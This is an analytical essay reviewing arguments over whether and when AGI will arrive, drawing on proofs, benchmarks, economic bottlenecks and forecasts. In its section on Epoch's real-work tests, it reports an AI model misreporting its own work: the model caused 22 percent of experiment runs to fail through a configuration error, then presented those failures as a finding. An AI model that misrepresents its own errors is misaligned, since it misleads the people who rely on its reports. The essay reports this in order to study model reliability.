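The other objection is that AI systems keep scoring higher on tests of general ability. Landgrebe and Smith answer with evidence that the tests are unreliable. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems taken from real projects. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On a newer set, partly drawn from private code, leading models at first scored about 23 percent, against more than 70 percent on the old one. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems were also harder, and that bad tests do not show that AGI is impossible.

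Some of the flaws made the models look worse than they were, because the tests rejected working programs. Leaked answers also cannot explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since no earlier proof existed. This is a problem for Landgrebe and Smith, who predict that tests built from constantly renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training.

Conversation is an even clearer test of the argument. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that the way people behave in dialogue cannot be modeled mathematically, so no program can emulate it. Because AGI would have to emulate it, they concluded that AGI is impossible. In a later book, published a few months before ChatGPT came out, they expected programs to fail to understand puns and to answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Chatbots still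 make mistakes, but they now explain puns and respond sensibly to emergencies, so the argument in this form would rule out something that machines already do.

A weaker version of the argument avoids this problem. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith accept that a computer can partly emulate a complex system, as a weather forecast partly emulates the weather. They now describe LLMs as partial models too. This view is consistent with everything chatbots can do, but it no longer implies that AGI is impossible. If partial models can converse, write software and prove theorems, Landgrebe and Smith need to identify something that general intelligence requires and no partial model could supply.

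### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical proof. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so some program could in principle behave as people do, but they claim that nobody could find such a program by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can draw error-free records of human behavior at will and use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Each record pairs a situation $s$ with a behavior $b$, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. Let $B$ be the set of all possible behaviors and $B_s$ the set of those that people might show in situation $s$. The task is to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, such that

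$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal D_n}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

Here $\mathcal D_n$ is the source of the records, $n$ is the length of a situation's description, and $|B_s|/|B|$ is the success rate of random guessing. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. This is a very weak requirement, because if people might do any of 2 things out of 100, the program only has to be right slightly more than 2 percent of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work with non-negligible probability, not every time.

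The proof relies on an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives sample questions with their yes-or-no answers and must determine whether some short, fast program answers all such questions correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for many problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

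Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it on the sample questions, test the resulting program on fresh ones, repeat this several times and keep the best program. If that program beat guessing, the perfect program would exist, and if not, it almost certainly wouldn't. The full argument is then:

1. To build human-like AI from data, an engineer has to solve Dr. Ingenia's problem.
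2. A fast method for Dr. Ingenia's problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
3. Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution.
4. So no engineer can build human-like AI from data in a realistic amount of time.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be like a human mind, and call existing systems "decoys."

### What the proof leaves out

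Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the first two premises are about different problems. The samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a fast program could imitate, so the second premise holds only for a learning method that works on all such sources. Building human-like AI requires only a method that works on one such source, human behavior. The proof uses $\mathcal D$ for both the arbitrary source and human behavior.

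Some sources are impossible for a learner to predict. If each answer were one digit of a message encrypted with a secret key, a short program containing the key would always be right, but a learner without the key could only guess. Human behavior, however, has a great deal of structure. For example, a record of chess games contains only moves that the rules allow.

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together. The general problem is NP-hard, but a computer can solve it quickly if each condition involves only two statements. Showing that a particular case is hard therefore requires showing that it lacks such helpful structure. Structure in the learner also helps. Convolutional networks look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, and this bias lets them learn from photographs much more easily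 than a method without it. Nobody knows whether an equally suitable bias exists for human behavior in general, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is feasible.

A defender might reply that people can carry out any procedure with pencil and paper, so records of their behavior must include some that are hopeless to learn. But a procedure is much easier to learn if the records include the written steps. If the records leave out something essential, such as the key to a code, a person given the same records could not predict the answers either.

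The proof's reasoning would also rule out abilities that machines already have. The mathematics would be the same if the records contained photographs and their labels instead of situations and behaviors. The proof would then show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, or to classify the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Neural networks have classified those images well since 2012.

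Van Rooij and colleagues expected people to object that AI seems to work. They reply that rigorous tests reveal large errors, and that existing systems do not meet even Dr. Ingenia's standard. The second claim is hard to believe of language models, which continue a person's sentence acceptably far more often than randomly chosen words would. The theorem is about how the difficulty grows as situations get longer, so success at any particular length does not contradict it. But for the same reason, the theorem does not establish whether situations of the length people deal with are already too hard.

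Mathematics provides a parallel. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) argues that discovering proofs is inherently hard, and notes that the argument applies to an infinite collection of statements taken together. It therefore does not rule out AI proving a single statement, such as the Riemann hypothesis.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) objects that evolution, a physical process, has already produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them were intractable, evolution would have needed exponentially good luck, unless the widely held belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions is wrong. A simpler explanation is that evolution never faced the worst case. Evolution did not learn from records of human behavior, so it is not a direct counterexample to the theorem, but it counts against the broader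 claim that making a mind is infeasible.

### The claim that AGI is not a real technology

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who object to the vagueness of the term, do not argue that AGI is too difficult to build. As premises, their argument is roughly this:

1. It makes sense to ask when a technology will arrive only if its name refers to something definite.
2. "AI" covers a jumble of unrelated systems, and "AGI" has no agreed meaning.
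3. So it makes no sense to ask when AGI will arrive.
4. People keep using these terms because they help to raise money and win political influence.

Bender traces the problem to the 1955 grant proposal in which John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence." They wanted funding for a mixture of projects, including programming languages and neural networks, and a name that would distinguish their work from the rival field of cybernetics. Today the label covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match faces and generate text. Bender argues that grouping these programs together makes them look like one technology that can learn anything, when each was built for its own purpose.

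That is a good reason not to treat progress in predicting proteins as evidence about chatbots. But the claim about purpose-built systems no longer fits the leading models. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote games, built a website and produced an economics paper, and nobody built a separate system for each task. If the second premise means that no single system can do many unrelated things, Claude Fable 5.2 is a counterexample. If it is only a point about wording, it is compatible with AI becoming able to do any job.

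The first premise is too strict. People disagree about exactly when a child becomes an adult, but everyone agrees that a 40-year-old is one. A forecaster can also ask when a machine will do something more definite than reach "AGI", such as pass Shane Legg's two-stage test. A test of particular tasks does not require a definition of intelligence, so it avoids Bender's objection that human intelligence is itself poorly defined.

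These objections do not refute the political part of the argument. Hanna and Bender describe Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, dismissing concern about AI's carbon emissions on the grounds that AGI will solve climate change. They also say that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later rejected. In both cases, a benefit that may never arrive was used to justify accepting harm or risk now. Whether AGI is near is a separate question. When Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said in January 2025 that AGI was coming "very, very soon," he was helping to launch Stargate, a huge investment in AI data centers. His statement is weak evidence either way, because he had a financial reason to make it whether or not it was true.

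## The view that capable AI will take decades to change the world

Some skeptics expect AI to keep improving quickly but doubt that the economy and society will change as fast. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They predicted that AI would take decades to transform the economy, and their argument does not depend on any limit to what machines can learn.

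Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they do not use "normal" to mean unimportant. They reject the idea that AI is something like a new species, an autonomous and perhaps superintelligent being whose progress determines everyone else's future. They offer "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice to treat AI as a tool that people can keep under control. Someone could accept the prediction but not the advice. For example, they might expect the economy to change slowly but think one badly misused system could still do enormous harm next year.

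### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three things that people often group together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Adoption happens when people and organizations decide to use those products. Each happens at its own pace, and the economic effect comes only after all three.

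Researchers might need only months to build a neural network that finds tumors in X-rays. A company then has to connect it to hospital record systems, test it on hospitals' own scanners, and persuade a regulator that it is safe. After that, every hospital has to decide whether to buy it, who is responsible if it misses a tumor, and what its radiologists should do differently. A more accurate network would make some of these decisions easier, but people would still have to make them.

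Electricity followed this pattern. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories did not get most of their productivity gains from electricity until the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old layout, in which shafts and belts carried power to every machine. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has publicly scored his own technology forecasts since 2018, has also warned that technologies take much longer to deploy than people expect from a demonstration.

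Earlier technologies were often adopted slowly, but their history does not establish how long AI will take. A factory needed new wiring, new machines and often a new building to benefit from electricity, whereas an office worker can start using a chatbot in a minute. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for some of this difference by considering highly consequential tasks separately. They also present their scenario as the median outcome, without attaching probabilities. A sudden change in one industry would therefore not refute their view, but a transformation of most of the economy within a few years would.

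Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani restated the position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but hold that the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organizations change. They criticize AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and note that some of the industry's fiercest critics share that expectation. They are also impatient with people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as one example.

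In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected scenarios in which AI suddenly accelerates and saw no need to plan for a world beyond the one they described. Kapoor and colleagues now want to measure whether AI is starting to automate AI research, because a fast acceleration would have to begin there. They do not assume that this automation will lead to superintelligence.

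### How slow steps limit fast ones

Medicine is their main example of a bottleneck. Some optimists say superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A common answer is that AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years.

Suppose that a project takes 100 weeks, of which 80 go into design and analysis and 20 into waiting for the results of a trial. If AI makes the design and analysis ten times faster, those 80 weeks shrink to 8. The project now takes 28 weeks, so it runs about 3.6 times faster, not ten. In general, if AI speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor of $s$ and leaves the rest alone, the whole process speeds up by

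$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

With $p=0.8$ and $s=10$, this is $1/(0.2+0.08)\approx3.6$. As $s$ grows without limit, $S$ approaches $1/(1-p)=5$. Even an AI that did its share instantly would still leave the 20 weeks of waiting. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors can speed up a program.

But AI may shorten the slow steps too. If it also halved the wait for the trial, the project would take 18 weeks and run 5.6 times faster, a larger speedup than instant design and analysis alone would give. Kapoor and colleagues agree that people too often stop thinking once they have found the bottleneck. They ask whether computer simulation could replace some drug testing and whether regulators could work differently.

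The disagreement is about what the slow steps consist of. AI could probably do much of the work of preparing an application to a regulator or finding suitable patients for a trial. But a trial that tests whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years has to last five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that predicts the result well. Other delays come from procedures that people want to keep. A court could rule faster if it stopped hearing the parties, but few people would accept its decisions.

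The formula also describes the duration of a single project, and the number of projects can grow even if each one still takes 20 weeks. A company with cheap AI might design 50 drugs at once instead of one, which would produce far more results in a year if it could find enough patients and clinics for 50 trials. But if all the projects needed a permit from the same small office, they would form a longer queue.

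In *Import AI 464*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) made a broader bet against the slow view. He thinks AI systems are gaining economically useful abilities faster than people are widening their comparative advantages (the kinds of work at which people remain relatively better). Clark has an interest in the answer because his company sells such systems, but he proposed judging the bet by a public test of freelance work.

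### Ege Erdil's forecast

Ege Erdil is hard to classify as an optimist or a skeptic. Erdil used to work at the research group Epoch AI and then co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation and put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 percent. In such an explosion, AI speeds up research into better AI, which speeds up the research further, until AI is better than any human expert.

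Erdil had explained his reasons for a long timeline earlier, in an April 2025 interview with Patel. He and Tamay Besiroglu, another of Mechanize's founders, compared the idea of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion." Engines mattered a great deal, but so did better farming, transport, finance and law, and a country with only engines would not have become rich. According to the summary in Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), they also thought progress depended on the growth of computing hardware. On this view, a million brilliant AI researchers would still have to wait for chips to run their experiments on.

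Another part of the case concerns AI's abilities. In *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett differed over how to interpret AI's uneven skills. Erdil thought that acting competently over long periods in a changing world might be a much harder problem than specialized reasoning. If he is right, an AI that excels at mathematics could still manage a warehouse poorly. Erdil expected large economic effects to take 30 years or more, while Barnett expected them in 10 to 15.

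In 2026, Erdil gave a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation. If such an explosion would bring full automation by 2040, then 20 of the 50 percentage points up to 2040 fall in the next two years, and the other 30 are spread over the following eleven. That is roughly 10 percent a year until 2029 and, if nothing has happened by then, about 4 percent a year afterward. This forecast makes sense for someone who thinks that AI is either very close to automating its own development or missing something that will take a long time to find. A person with a median of 2040 can therefore take the possibility of drastic change by 2028 quite seriously.

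The forecast has also changed. In April 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu gave dates of 2045 or later and did not find an intelligence explosion plausible, according to Metacast. A one-in-five chance within about two years is a substantial change from that, although the dates may not refer to exactly the same milestone. In the long run, Erdil expects machines to take over all work, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which more and more of people's jobs consists of controlling AI.

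### How well models do open-ended work

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. There is good reason to expect a gap, because developers can use reinforcement learning wherever a program can check the answer. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a checkable result. But when Kapoor and colleagues asked agents built on leading models to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

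Epoch AI has run a broader test, using its own staff's work. It began with a researcher, Anson Ho, who gave tasks from his job to the best available agents. He wanted evidence from real work because the usual benchmarks all had similar weaknesses, as he explains in *How close is AI to taking my job*. The agents failed every task, though he expected them to succeed by the end of the decade.

The organization then expanded the experiment in October 2026, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would. Graders checked each result against the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work, and a score of 100 percent meant that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra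 tied for the highest average score, 65 percent.

That does not mean the models could do 65 percent of the jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

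In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The experiment would have passed an automated check because the code ran and produced numbers, so a person had to ask whether the result made sense to notice the problem. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

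Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none met its standard for employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two were roughly level at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the benchmarks did not measure something that mattered a good deal in practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly concluded from other evidence, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that Astra solved extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what the user wanted.

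Hong also found that two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. This last fault is serious in a system meant to work alone, because the system can't correct weaknesses it doesn't recognize.

The test is small, and the staff of a research group do an unusual mix of work. The freelance test that Clark mentioned, the Remote Labor Index, covers a wider range, with 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, or 6, when the test first came out. Claude Fable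 5 later reached 15.8 percent, or 38 projects, compared with 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. The newer models also had better software around them, which accounts for an unknown part of the gain.

These results confirm that a gap exists, but it is less clear that the gap is growing. Models have also improved quickly on open-ended work, and there is no common scale for comparing a rise from 6 projects to 38 with a proof of a famous conjecture. Fable's average on Epoch's tasks rose from 65 percent for version 5.1 to 82 percent for version 5.2, though the two scores are comparable only if both rounds were equally hard.

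Steady improvement can also have sudden effects, because a customer usually needs the whole job done properly. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently 82 percent of the time, it would satisfy all 20 in only 2 percent of its attempts. At 97 percent per requirement, it would succeed in 54 percent of attempts. This is why a model can be nearly useless as a replacement for a worker until shortly before it becomes a good one. The figures are only illustrative, since real requirements are not independent.

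### Use, prices and productivity

AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this because organizations take time to change. Hong and colleagues argue instead that the models' work is still not good enough. A person has to find and fix the mistakes, and if that takes four hours on a job that used to take ten, the work goes at most 2.5 times faster, however quickly the model produces its draft. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, since better models will have large economic effects soon after they arrive if ability is the main obstacle, but much later if adoption is.

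Epoch's own experience supports the explanation based on ability. It dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. Epoch adopted the model quickly once it was good enough. But Epoch is a small organization full of people who study AI, and a bad chart doesn't injure anyone. A hospital would have adopted an equally reliable tool more slowly.

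Many jobs also include work that no amount of skill with a computer can replace. In One Useful Thing, Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. This definition deliberately leaves out most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. For the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 city and county governments. The business will earn money only if sellers decide to pay for the newsletter.

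People are taking up AI quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Falling prices remove one of the obstacles that slowed electrification. But daily users include people who ask a chatbot for recipes every evening, and even someone who uses AI all day at work may be doing the same job in the same way, like the factory owners who kept their belts and shafts.

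Studies that measured work directly have often found smaller effects than users reported. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to payroll records and found no measurable effect on earnings or hours, although users reported saving about 3 percent of their time. Both studies involved much weaker models than those of late 2026, so they are better evidence that self-reports are unreliable than of what AI can now add.

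According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and perhaps as much as 3 times. Anthropic should be one of the easiest places to adopt AI, because its staff build the models, know how to use them and need no regulator's permission to change how they write code. An overall gain of 1.9 times is large for any company, but much smaller than the gains AI can bring on individual programming tasks.

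This number alone cannot settle the argument, because the bottleneck formula allows more than one explanation for it. AI might be making 53 percent of the work ten times faster and leaving the rest unchanged, in which case even a perfect model would raise the overall speedup only to about 2.1. Or it might be making every part of the work 1.9 times faster, in which case better models could raise the figure much higher. To tell these apart, someone would have to record how long each stage of the research takes, including waits for computing time and for people's decisions, and see which stages shrink as models improve.

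## The case that AGI is near or already here

People who expect AGI soon see METR's figure for Anthropic as an early sign that progress will speed up. They reason that if AI already helps a company improve its models nearly twice as fast, better models should help more, and each generation could arrive sooner than the last. They also point to two longer records, of how difficult a task models can finish and how well they predict text. A smaller group thinks current models already have general intelligence.

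### The length of task that models can finish

METR tests AI agents on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do many of the same tasks to find out how long they take. For each model it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the chance of success is 50 percent, and METR calls $h$ the model's time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

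Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview held the record at about 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

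The growth has also sped up. METR (2026) calculated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Seven doublings from 16 hours would bring it to about 2,000 hours, or a working year. Counting from May 2026, that would happen in early 2028 at the fastest of these rates, in late 2028 at the middle one and in early 2030 at the slowest.

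Large errors in the starting point hardly change this conclusion. If METR has overstated the horizon tenfold, the date comes ten months later at the fastest growth rate and less than two years later at the slowest. Anyone who thinks a year-long horizon is decades away therefore has to argue that growth will slow sharply or that the tasks measure the wrong thing.

The measurements are roughest at the top of the range. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) introduced an updated set of tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes far longer tasks and more open-ended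 ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

### A sudden improvement in predicting text

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, of its models since GPT-3.5. This is the average next-token loss from the first stage of training, measured here on the company's own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, that GPT-4, at 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the figures are in nats, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the model at 0.76.

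In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. At the new rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could produce a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics. He concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but points out that its researchers have often missed simple ideas for years.

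In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw gives a more ordinary explanation for the acceleration, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of delayed research at once. OpenAI similarly credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation. A backlog of research can let a company improve very quickly, but only until the backlog is used up.

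The sevenfold figure also depends on how little the loss changed before. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and was far more capable. Most of the gain in those years came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises the same limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also publishes Anthropic's own falling loss curve. The data therefore show that one source of progress has revived after a long pause, not that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster.

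### AI that speeds up AI research

The most radical argument for short timelines is that AI could speed up its own development. Suppose doubling the capability of the best models takes 12 months. The next doubling is harder, because researchers find the easy improvements first, but the better models also speed up the research. If each doubling makes the next one harder by a factor $d$ and the research faster by a factor $a$, the second doubling takes $12\,(d/a)$ months, the third takes $12\,(d/a)^2$, and so on.

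With $d=1.5$ and $a=2$, each doubling takes 25% less time than the one before, and four doublings take 33 months. With $a=1.2$, each takes 25% more time than the one before, and four take 69 months. AI speeds up research in both cases, but progress keeps accelerating only in the first. A shortage of chips, electricity or data would eventually end that acceleration, though perhaps not before the models had passed human ability.

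METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence so far about the size of the speedup. Strictly, its figure of 1.9 means that a benchmark index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts AI's share at about 80 percent. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

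The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused that. Anthropic's jump in late 2025 looks similar, so it may be the same one-time gain arriving later. This objection is serious because a single jump followed by steady progress gives no sign that AI is speeding up its own development. If it is, the pace should rise again as the models improve.

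Experiments on particular tasks provide evidence of a substantial speedup. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight. That is a large difference between two models released in the same year, though it comes from one task whose result is easy to measure.

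OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, agents working alone at the company completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success varied greatly with the kind of work. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 percent of the time at launching them. OpenAI still describes people as central to the research.

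An earlier test was much less encouraging. METR had six models try to improve on the results of a public contest in which volunteers had already cut the time needed to train a small language model from 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained 1 and 1.5 percent with up to $10,000 each. METR estimates, with some uncertainty, that each percentage point costs $2,500 in human work, so people would have gained about 4 percent for the same money. Newer models have since replaced both.

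Forecasts based on this kind of evidence vary widely. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and found near-complete automation of its research plausible by the end of 2027. A simpler model by METR's Thomas Kwa, summarized in METR's *Notes*, put 99 percent automation around 2032. Kwa published it in February 2026, before most of that year's acceleration.

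### Forecasts that have moved

Demis Hassabis told Axios in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, or between 2030 and 2035. By May 2026 he suggested about 2030 or possibly sooner, and in October he said two to three years, or 2028 to 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* links the change partly to progress in agents. Although The Free Press Journal notes that news outlets disagree about the figures he gave in between, his estimate has clearly moved earlier.

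The October forecast is bold because Hassabis defines AGI strictly. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. In April he also listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. He therefore agrees with skeptics about much of what current systems lack, and disagrees mainly about how long it will take to fix.

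Shane Legg has raised his estimate of the odds of an easier target, minimal AGI, which he had given a 50 percent chance by 2028. On November 25, 2026, he put the chance of reaching it before 2028, then about 13 months away, at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind more sharply. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason. His 2030 forecast depends on that progress carrying over to work where answers can't be checked automatically.

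Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has moved his forecast both later and earlier. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development and rapidly becomes superintelligent. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he moved his median forecast from 2027 to 2034 because progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. Part of the apparent delay may come from comparing different milestones, since the headline refers to AGI but the article also gives 2034 for superintelligence and the early 2030s for autonomous coding. The article appeared in October, and in November Kokotajlo returned to 2027.

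All four men were watching the same models and results, so their revisions are not four independent pieces of evidence. Other well-informed people, such as Ege Erdil, whose median is 2040, saw those results too and still expect a longer wait. The shift is still significant, because forecasters who had recently given later dates brought them forward by several years within months.

### The exchange in *Nature*

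In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that there is no need to wait. Belkin is the same researcher who studied double descent. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence means broad and flexible competence at a human level. It does not require perfection, expertise in everything or a humanlike mechanism.
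2. We attribute intelligence to other people on the basis of what they do, and should apply the same standard to machines.
3. Current models show such competence in conversation and across a wide range of tests.
4. So current models have general intelligence.

The first premise removes several common objections. No person is an expert in every field, and people make mistakes constantly, so a model's errors cannot disqualify it unless they are worse or more damaging than human ones. Under the second premise, skeptics must explain why they would accept evidence of intelligence from a stranger but reject the same evidence from a program.

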